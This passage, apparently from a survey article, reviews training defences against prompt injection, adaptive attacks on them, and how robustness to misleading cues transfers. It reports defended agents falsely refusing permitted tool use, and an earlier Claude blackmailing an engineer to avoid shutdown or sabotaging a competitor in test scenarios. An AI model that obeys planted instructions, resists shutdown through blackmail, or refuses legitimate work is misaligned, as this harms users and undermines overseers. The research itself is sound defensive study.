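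Consistency training also made the models assist more with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for this, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The models had been trained to misbehave in other ways, so the size of the increase may not carry over to ordinary assistants. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. The word "entrench" in their title is stronger than their measurements support, because they measured how often models misbehaved after the training, not how hard it would be to correct them later.

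## Training models to ignore instructions planted in documents

The clean and cued prompts of consistency training have a close parallel in security. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to give it the top score. The danger is greatest for *agents*, models that use tools such as email and web browsers, because a planted instruction can make them send out private data. Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, a prompt injection comes from a third party who controls only the document.

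The planted text is the cue, and the same document without it is the clean prompt. The model has to learn to judge an instruction by its source, not just its wording, because "Forward this to Anna" is an order when the user writes it but only text when it appears in an email. The model also has to keep using the document's information. If a user wants to replace any shoes rated below 4.0 and a shop's page gives a rating of 3.2, the agent should use that rating to decide what to do next. An irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem is easier to handle, because it doesn't matter who wrote it.

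### Separate channels for instructions and data

Early payphones had a similar weakness. They sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Phone companies fixed this by separating the two channels, and Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, did the same for language models:

1. A program puts the trusted instruction and the data into separate fields, which it marks with reserved tokens.
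2. It removes such markers from the data, so that an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the instruction in the first field and ignore any in the second. Some training examples have an extra instruction in the data, but the target response never follows it.

On a Llama model, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that used the model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

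Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training loss. StruQ raises the probability of the right response, but there are so many possible responses that this barely lowers the probability of the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on both. In one example, the user asks for a Python function, and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred response y₊ is the function, and the rejected response y₋ is "No, dinosaurs are extinct". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

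−ln σ(m), with m = β ln[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β ln[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)],

where x is the input with the planted question, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β is 0.1. No one has to write or label anything, because both the planted questions and the responses come from an existing dataset.

The strongest gradient-based or similar attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B Instruct 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. This test used 208 examples and a single planted instruction, which was to print a fixed phrase.

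### A defence that learned to ignore the last instruction

In training, SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the user's request follows a system message with its own instructions, and the trained model sometimes responded to the request with an empty message.

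Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data instead. It also uses the original model's responses as training targets, as consistency training does. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where SEP is a benchmark that plants harmless requests in short texts.

| Position of planted text, source of responses | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | SEP: attacks that succeed |
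|---|---|---|---|
| **No training** | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| **End only, own responses** | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| **Start or end, own responses** | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| **Start or end, older model's responses** | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| **Start or end, GPT-5's responses** | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |

The two models with no successful attacks on AgentDojo also completed few tasks, so their apparent security is of little use. The best model completed more tasks than the untrained one because it made fewer errors when calling tools, but Chen and colleagues could not determine why it made fewer. The other models they tested showed no such gain. Training on responses from GPT-5, a stronger model, produced a worse defence than training on the model's own responses, perhaps because it also had to change the model's style.

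### When attackers adapt

These test sets use the same planted texts against every model, but a real attacker can try many versions against the defended model and keep the one that works. Meta-SecAlign fails almost completely against such *adaptive attacks*, and two methods from 2026 are meant to fix this.

A model may answer the user and then follow instructions planted in a document, all in the same response. DPO can only prefer or reject that response as a whole. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each token, as on-policy consistency training does, with the planted text as the cue. Training can then discourage the tokens that carry out the attacker's task and keep those that answer the user.

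Peng and colleagues tested defences on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, using an attacker model trained separately against each defence with reinforcement learning. With ten attempts per example, the attacker succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. But Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, attacked SecOPD with a different method, a search that tries up to 800 versions of an attack, and succeeded on 86.7% of examples.

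SecPO changes both the loss and the training attacks. In DPO, the margin m compares the model in training with the original model when both receive the attacked input, which easily misleads the original. SecPO gives the original model the clean input instead. Suppose the planted text shifts the original model's log-odds towards the attacker's response by 100, and training has undone half of that shift. With β at 0.1, DPO's margin is 5, so the strength of the training signal, σ(−m), has fallen to 0.007 and learning has nearly stopped. SecPO's margin is −5, so its signal is still 0.993.

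The method also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, one language model proposes eight versions of the planted text, a second scores how well each works against the current model, and the search repeats 30 times. Training then uses the best version. Chen and colleagues ran this search on Llama 3.1 8B and reused the data for Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

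| Test | No training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SEP, fixed attacks** | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| **SEP, search with 800 attempts** | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| **SEP, trained attacker with 10 attempts** | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| **AgentDojo, fixed attacks** | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| **AgentDojo, search with 800 attempts** | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Without an attack, the SecPO model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% for the untrained one. Stronger training attacks alone reduced the success rate of the search on SEP from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%.

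The training and test attacks came from different search methods, which makes the result more convincing. But the AgentDojo search covered only 80 cases, so 8.8% is seven successes. The same Berkeley researchers contributed to all five defences described so far, and others have had little time to attack the newest ones.

### Other shortcuts that defences learn

Models trained to ignore planted instructions can also ignore the last instruction outside agent tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless MMLU questions in one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. With SecAlign it refused 3.5% and 34%, and without a defence 0.5% and 4%. Both defences train models on data where the text to ignore comes last, so one would expect the models to learn this shortcut.

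Words that are common in attacks, such as "override", can also be a shortcut, but the evidence is weaker for trained models than for external filters that screen their input. On 113 harmless prompts with such words, Llama 3 refused 7.1% without a defence and 15.9% with SecAlign, while Mistral with SecAlign refused none. LakeraGuard, a commercial filter, and ProtectAIv2, an open one, flagged 58.5% and 53.9%, 40 to 50 percentage points more than on ordinary safe prompts. The words explain only part of that increase, since the filters still flagged 47.7% and 23.8% of the same prompts after Li and colleagues removed the words.

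An overall score can hide a shortcut of this kind. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a filter that learned during fine-tuning to rely on which website a page came from. The version saved after the first pass through the data did not have this fault on Wikipedia pages, but it scored slightly lower overall than the final version (0.934 against 0.941), so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the version with the shortcut.

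### The Autonomy Tax

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, argue that defence training makes agents incompetent. They gave small models the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with a limit of ten steps per task. The tasks were harmless, but they added attack-like phrases to about 30% of tool results. They also checked whether the agent's first action, chosen before it saw any tool result, was valid.

| Model and defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
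|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B, none** | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| **Llama 3 8B, StruQ** | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| **Llama 3 8B, SecAlign** | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign** | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| **Mistral 7B, none** | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| **Mistral 7B, StruQ** | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| **Mistral 7B, SecAlign** | 53.6% | 1.0% |

SecAlign models often replied that they could not access files, even though the prompt listed tools for doing so. When the software prompted them to try again, they kept refusing until the task ran out of steps. Llama with StruQ usually recovered from such loops, although Li and Zhao describe them as unrecoverable. It failed on the first step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80% of them.

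The refusals are probably due largely to how Li and Zhao trained their version of SecAlign. In their example training pair, the preferred response warns about instructions in a file and declines to follow them, but doesn't do what the user asked. In the original SecAlign, the preferred response completes the user's task. The completion rates are also uncertain, because completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100% for every model. Either no agent ever finished with a wrong result, or the rates include wrong results.

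Li and Zhao also report that defences made models worse at refusing attacks. On 289 attack prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. But they had selected 160 of these prompts because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not, and the other 129 because they got past several defences, so the test was bound to show a fall. Their results on false refusals are more informative, though they selected those prompts too. On 61 harmless technical texts with words like "bypass", the false refusal rate rose from zero to 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign.

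*Meta-SecAlign* offers the best available reply, since it traces the failure to the position of the planted text and largely removes that failure. Li and Zhao's own results support this, with a loss of only one point. They object that developers would have to know which content is hostile to mark it as untrusted. But Chen and colleagues' scheme requires knowing only the source, so a developer can mark every tool result as untrusted. When Li and Zhao did this, Meta-SecAlign completed 89.7% of the tasks. Their objection has more force when one file mixes trusted and untrusted text, which SecPO does not cover either.

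Results for agents this small also depend heavily on the software around them. *DefenseComposer* (2026) ran the same 8B version of Meta-SecAlign through a different interface, where it and the undefended model each completed 2 of 40 harmless tasks. No attack succeeded against either model, probably because neither could use its tools reliably.

### Commercial models and the attacks that remain

OpenAI trains its models on an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on conflicts between these levels, with new attacks generated during training. Programs check the answers, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). The model's average score on 16 robustness benchmarks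 rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and it reached the ceiling of OpenAI's internal test with fixed prompt injections. Guo and colleagues note that such training can teach models to refuse too often as a shortcut, but report that their model became more helpful on general safety tests.

On DTaP, a harder set of agent tasks with fixed attacks, Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 7.6% of the time against their SecPO version of Qwen. They cite a rate of 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ran in different agent software, so the ranking is only approximate. Security can still make models at this level less useful. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to excessive refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

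The attacks that still succeed against SecPO tend to present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task. If users also want agents to follow legitimate instructions in documents, such as the installation steps for a program, an agent cannot stop these attacks just by knowing where an instruction came from. It has to judge which steps the user would have authorised, which Chen and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

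## Whether resistance to one cue carries over to others

Developers can train only against the cues they know about, but a deployed model will encounter others. Robustness training is therefore much more useful if it also helps with held-out cues, meaning cues that did not appear in training.

Early tests of whether resistance carries over between cues used natural language inference models. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MNLI with product of experts, which trains a model alongside one that uses only the cue. They trained a separate model for each of three cues: word overlap, patterns in the hypothesis alone, and sentence length. They then tested every model on HANS and six other challenge sets. The last column shows results from combining the predictions of three models,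 one per cue, that were trained on reweighted examples instead.

| Challenge set | Ordinary training | Against word overlap | Against hypothesis patterns | Against length | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HANS (word overlap)** | 63.8% | 71.0% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 72.5% |
| **Pairs a hypothesis-only model gets wrong** | 72.2% | 71.4% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| **Misleading patterns in the hypothesis** | 73.9% | 70.1% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
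| **Misleading word pairs** | 65.4% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| **Antonyms** | 85.6% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
| **Premise and hypothesis swapped** | 82.6% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| **Mismatched lengths** | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 82.7% | 83.1% |

Training against word overlap raised the HANS score by 7.2 points but lowered the score on five of the other six sets. Most of these losses are about a point and could be due to chance. The largest, 3.8 points, is only 14 pairs in a set of about 370. The table is better evidence that the gain was mostly limited to word overlap than that the training lowered performance on the other sets. Training against length lowered the HANS score by 4.3 points, though HANS scores can vary by that much between runs of the same method.

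Training one model to resist all three cues did not work. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the example weights for the three cues, the HANS score fell to 54.6%. When they put all three biased models into one product of experts, it fell to 61.5%. The product of experts treats the cues as independent evidence, but a short hypothesis is also more likely to have all its words in the premise, so the method probably corrects for some evidence twice. Combining three separate models worked better, but it triples the computation, and combining three ordinary models might also have beaten a single model.

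*Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020) reports more success with a single model in question answering. Its weights also reflect how strong each cue is in the training data. The model gained about two points on average across six unseen datasets, while other debiasing methods gained less than half a point.

### How removing one cue can expose another

Steinmann and colleagues warn that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit an unknown one. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues called this a "Whac-a-Mole" effect in image classifiers, where correcting for one cue seemed to increase reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that performance on some groups can get worse even if the model's use of the second cue has not changed.

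Suppose restaurant reviews contain two independent cues. The content has a weight of 2.20, as before. Cue A matches the label 95% of the time and has a weight of 2.94, and cue B matches it 80% of the time and has a weight of 1.39. In a review where the content and B point to the right label and A to the wrong one, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39, or about 0.6, so the model is right. If training teaches the model to ignore B, which happened to offset A in this review, the total falls to about −0.7 and the model is wrong.

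The model gets reviews where both cues mislead wrong with or without B, since their total is about −2.1 with B and −0.7 without it. Removing A instead would leave a total of at least 2.20 − 1.39 ≈ 0.8 whenever the content points to the right label, so the model would be right in all these groups. It is therefore better to remove the strongest cue first, and a developer may not need to remove them all.

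Alavi proved for a simple linear model that worst-group accuracy never falls as training removes more cues, though accuracy on other groups can. Neural networks trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, such as a tint and a border, showed the same pattern, but the experiments did not include text. Real networks may also rely more on one cue after training removes another. According to the gradient starvation account, this happens because using the removed cue had reduced the error from which the model could have learned the remaining one.

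### Training on many cues at once

Training on a wide range of cues might teach a model a more general resistance to them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 whose errors they could trace to a cue. For instance, an umbrella can lead a model to say the weather is rainy when the picture shows sunlight. For each cue, they generated ten new images that contained it.

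They fine-tuned two open models on the generated images for most of the cues and tested them on the original images for a fifth of the cues, which the training had left out:

| Training images | Llama 3.2 11B: held-out cues | Llama 3.2 11B: ordinary images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: held-out cues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| **Ordinary** | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
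| **Misleading** | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| **Both kinds** | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Accuracy on held-out cues roughly doubled, far more transfer than in the inference models. The test covered only about 25 cues, but the gains are much too large to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. The models also seem to have learned to reject the obvious answer, since they lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary images. This rule would have worked well in training, because the cue was misleading in every image made to contain one. It would also have worked on the test. Guessing scored 40.7%, so many questions must have had only two options, and on those a model only has to reject the tempting one. Adding ordinary images to the training recovered about half of the loss and kept most of the gain.

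### From a user's suggestion to eight other cues

Chua and colleagues gave the most detailed results for language models. They trained GPT-3.5 with BCT, which teaches a model to respond to a cued prompt as it would without the cue. The training used only one cue, a user's suggested answer. They then tested the model on eight held-out cues, using questions from other datasets. A lower ratio means a larger reduction in biased reasoning. The control model was trained without cues.

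| Held-out cue | Rate before training | Ratio, control | Ratio, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A worked example with the wrong answer to the same question** | 36% | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| **The user asks "Are you sure?"** | 50% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| **Black squares beside answers** | 52% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| **An irrelevant fact about one option** | 14% | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| **The outcome of a bet, when the task is to judge the odds** | 34% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
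| **A wrong answer planted as the model's own** | 33% | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| **An argument for a wrong answer** | 67% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| **The order of the options** | 51% | 0.94 | 0.95 |

On average, BCT reduced the effect of these cues by 37% and the control reduced it by 12%, so about a third of the reduction came from extra training alone. BCT's reductions ranged from 71% for the mislabelled worked example to 5% for the order of the options. The strongest cue, an argument for a wrong answer, still had a rate of 59%.

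Imran and colleagues tested the other direction, training models to resist the argument and then testing them on five other cues from the same collection. They compared BCT with rate matching, which rewards the model for choosing the cued option equally often with and without the cue. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods reduced switching towards the held-out cues by similar amounts. In gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching reduced average switching across those cues, mainly because the model trained with BCT became more likely to stick with a wrong answer presented as its own.

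That cue was the only one of the five spread over more than one turn of conversation, so training on single prompts may not have prepared the model for it. Alternatively, a model trained to discount other people's arguments may give more weight to what it appears to have said itself. The two studies are hard to compare because Imran and colleagues trained on fairly easy questions and tested on Humanity's Last Exam. They suspect that this difference in difficulty is why BCT achieved less than it had for Chua and colleagues.

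### From claimed majorities to experts and distractions

Epistemic Independence Training, by Wang and colleagues, rewards a model for right answers and penalises it for following a wrong claim. The only cues they used in training were claims about what most people believe. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on the test questions. In the first three rows, the cue points to the wrong option, and in the last, the right answer is listed second.

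| Cue | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unchanged answers before | Unchanged answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimed majority (trained)** | 70.1% | 83.3% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| **Claimed expert opinion** | 73.1% | 75.6% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| **Irrelevant information** | 45.9% | 85.0% | 40.6% | 79.7% |
| **Option order** | 47.7% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 36.4% |

The paper concludes that resistance transfers to other cues based on content but not to the order of options. The evidence that it transfers to expert opinion is weak. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on clean prompts but by only 2.5 points on prompts with wrong expert claims, so the gap between the two widened from 3.9 points to 8.8. The gain under wrong expert claims was larger on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where accuracy rose from 26.5% to 43.0%. With two options, 43% is still worse than guessing, so the model followed the supposed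 expert more often than not.

The gain of 39 points for irrelevant information is also uncertain. The untrained model's four scores for this cue are almost identical on the 432 test questions and the 246 validation questions, even though the two sets cover different subjects, which looks like a copying error. If the scores belong to the validation questions, accuracy there rose by 28 points and the gain on the test questions is unknown. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the test questions rose by 6 points.

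The special reward does not seem to cause the transfer. Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation, trained with the same kind of cue, also reached about 85% under irrelevant information, and both did slightly better than Epistemic Independence Training under wrong expert claims.

### From one kind of failure to another

Gautam and colleagues asked whether consistency training against one kind of failure helps with others that look quite different. They trained separate versions of Gemma 3 27B on sycophancy, jailbreaks, or conversations in which the user rejects every answer, and tested each version on all three. They also tested an attack that supplies the opening words of a compliant reply. The distress scores range from 0 to 10 and are for mathematics puzzles. MLPCT, one of the internal methods, matches the model's activations.

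| Training | Sycophancy: ratio | Jailbreaks that succeed | Distress under rejection | Extra compliance from planted openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| **Sycophancy (MLPCT)** | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| **Jailbreaks (BCT)** | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| **Repeated rejection (BCT)** | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training the model to resist jailbreaks cut sycophancy by more than half, although the training contained no sycophancy prompts. But training it to stay calm under rejection raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues propose that training against one failure reduces another when both need the same correction, and worsens it when they need opposite corrections. For example, a model that has learned to stay calm and keep helping a difficult user will also keep helping one who asks for something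 dangerous.

This explanation fits the rejection training well but the jailbreak training less well. If BCT had taught the model to resist misleading text, it should above all have made jailbreaks less successful, but their success rate on ClearHarm did not fall. Perhaps the model learned to respond to any wrapped prompt more as it would to a plain one, and failed on ClearHarm for another reason. Training on jailbreaks also reduced distress almost as much as training on rejection did, even though jailbreak training teaches the model to refuse and rejection training teaches it to stay engaged.

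The table also covers only one model, and each row is a different combination of method and training data. Sycophancy training may have increased distress because of the method, since all the internal methods had that effect when Gautam and colleagues used them to train on rejection directly. The last column subtracts how often the model complies without the planted words, so it can fall simply because the model complies more with plain requests.

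Transfer was more reliable between cues of the same form. Harmless facts about someone's life can lead a model to answer as that person, even if the person is a dictator, and to express their opinions. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma on facts about Hitler and tested it on 43 other people and characters. After BCT, it no longer adopted any of these identities. However, no method worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it. In a separate experiment, models had learned to misbehave when their system prompt contained a certain sentence. BCT with that sentence as the cue also reduced misbehaviour when the prompt contained a paraphrase of it.

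### When training resembles the test too closely

Anthropic had the same problem with its own models. In tests using fictional scenarios, an earlier version of Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competitor's work to reach a goal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

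But training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model may have learned to behave well in one recognisable kind of story, which would make the story itself a cue for good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it removes the evidence of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

A very different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did as well on the original test and better on the audits. About 3 million tokens of these conversations had the same effect on the test as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled it. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%. None of this material described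 situations like those in the test.

The advice differed from the test, but it may also have worked because Claude had rewritten each piece to fit the constitution more closely. Without that rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so training data unlike the test achieved little on its own. The scenarios that resembled the test did not go through the same rewriting, so it is unclear how a model trained on them would have done on the audits if their responses had been equally good.

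Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the principles in their documents. Examples of good behaviour usually fit several rules, just as the 1,000 reviews fit two tasks, and the documents seem to influence which rule the model learns.

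### Similar cues and removable text

In Chua and colleagues' results, resistance did not consistently carry over better to cues that resembled the trained one. The two held-out cues closest to a user's suggestion are the planted answer and the mislabelled worked example, since both state that a particular option is right. Their ratios were 0.74 and 0.29. The ratio for the black squares, which state nothing, fell between these at 0.41.

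Cues that look alike may work differently inside the model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed types of sycophancy. A classifier given only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time, while the three types were perfectly separable in the model's activations from layer 14 onward. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites similar findings that agreement and flattery lie along independent directions in the activations.

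These behaviours also arise at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from different stages. Every model that had only been pre-trained already deferred to claims in the prompt. After further training, most models also began giving up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when a user objected and named another answer.

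These differences make uneven transfer less surprising, but they do not predict where it will occur. Training GPT-3.5 to resist a claim in the prompt also greatly reduced the effect of the objection "Are you sure?". That objection included no alternative answer, so it may not have triggered the behaviour that Yao and colleagues describe.

Whether a cue consists of added text is a better predictor of whether resistance carries over to it. Neither BCT nor Epistemic Independence Training reduced the effect of option order, and Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains nothing for the model to learn to ignore. But BCT also hardly reduced the effect of an argument for a wrong answer, which is added text. Unlike most of the other cues, which only draw attention to an option, an argument also supplies reasoning that the model can copy into its own.

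Gupta and colleagues found that the position of the text also matters for two internal methods, which complicates some of these comparisons. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the claimed majority and the irrelevant information came after the options, while the expert's opinion was written into one of the options. The larger gain for irrelevant information may therefore be due to its position rather than its type.

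### Variety in the training cues

There is more direct evidence that varying the wording of the training cue helps. When Chua and colleagues used a single wording of the user's suggestion rather than many paraphrases, the average ratio on held-out cues was 0.80 instead of 0.63. The control, trained without any cues, reached 0.88, so about two thirds of BCT's benefit on held-out cues depended on this variety. With many paraphrases, the model has to learn something broader than ignoring one particular sentence.

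In SpuriVerse, accuracy on held-out cues rose with the number of cues in the training set. The researchers kept the set the same size by filling the rest with ordinary images, so the share of misleading images also rose, and either change could explain the gain. Kutasov and colleagues found a small but significant improvement when they added varied system prompts and tool descriptions to Claude's reinforcement learning, even though the tools were no use in the tasks.

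Imran and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained on one more cue, mislabelled worked examples, as well as arguments. However, BCT now reduced switching towards held-out cues by about as much as rate matching did.

### Learning to resist whatever the user adds

A model that rejects every suggestion can also do well on held-out cues. Neither Chua and colleagues nor Imran and colleagues could have detected this, because all their test cues pointed to wrong options.

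Wang and colleagues tested some cues that pointed to the right answer. A model they trained only on majorities that were wrong also did worse when an expert's claim was right. Training on claims that were right half the time avoided most of this decline. Accuracy with a correct expert claim rose from 82.5% to 87.9%, although the share of unchanged answers fell from 87.9% to 84.2%.

A rule against changing answers can do harm when the new information is good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with DPO to keep a correct answer when a user questioned it. They then tested whether the models would correct a wrong answer when given a reference note with the relevant facts.

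In three of the models, the training reduced yielding to unsupported pressure on all four datasets, but in 9 of these 12 cases it also made the model worse at using evidence. The largest loss was in Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset. Yielding fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which the model corrected its errors also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a note and by 48.9 when it came as the user's own claim. Because the drop was no smaller for the note, the model seems to have learned to hold on to its first answer rather than just to distrust the user. On mathematics problems, the same training seems to have taught it to distrust the user, since the correction rate fell by 18.3 points for the note and 53.2 for the user's claim.

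The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, became more likely to yield on all four datasets. It had rarely yielded before the training, so it had less room to improve.

Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same attention heads and neurons drive both kinds of change, which may be why it is hard to suppress one and keep the other. Training on both goals at once helped, but the two still did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.
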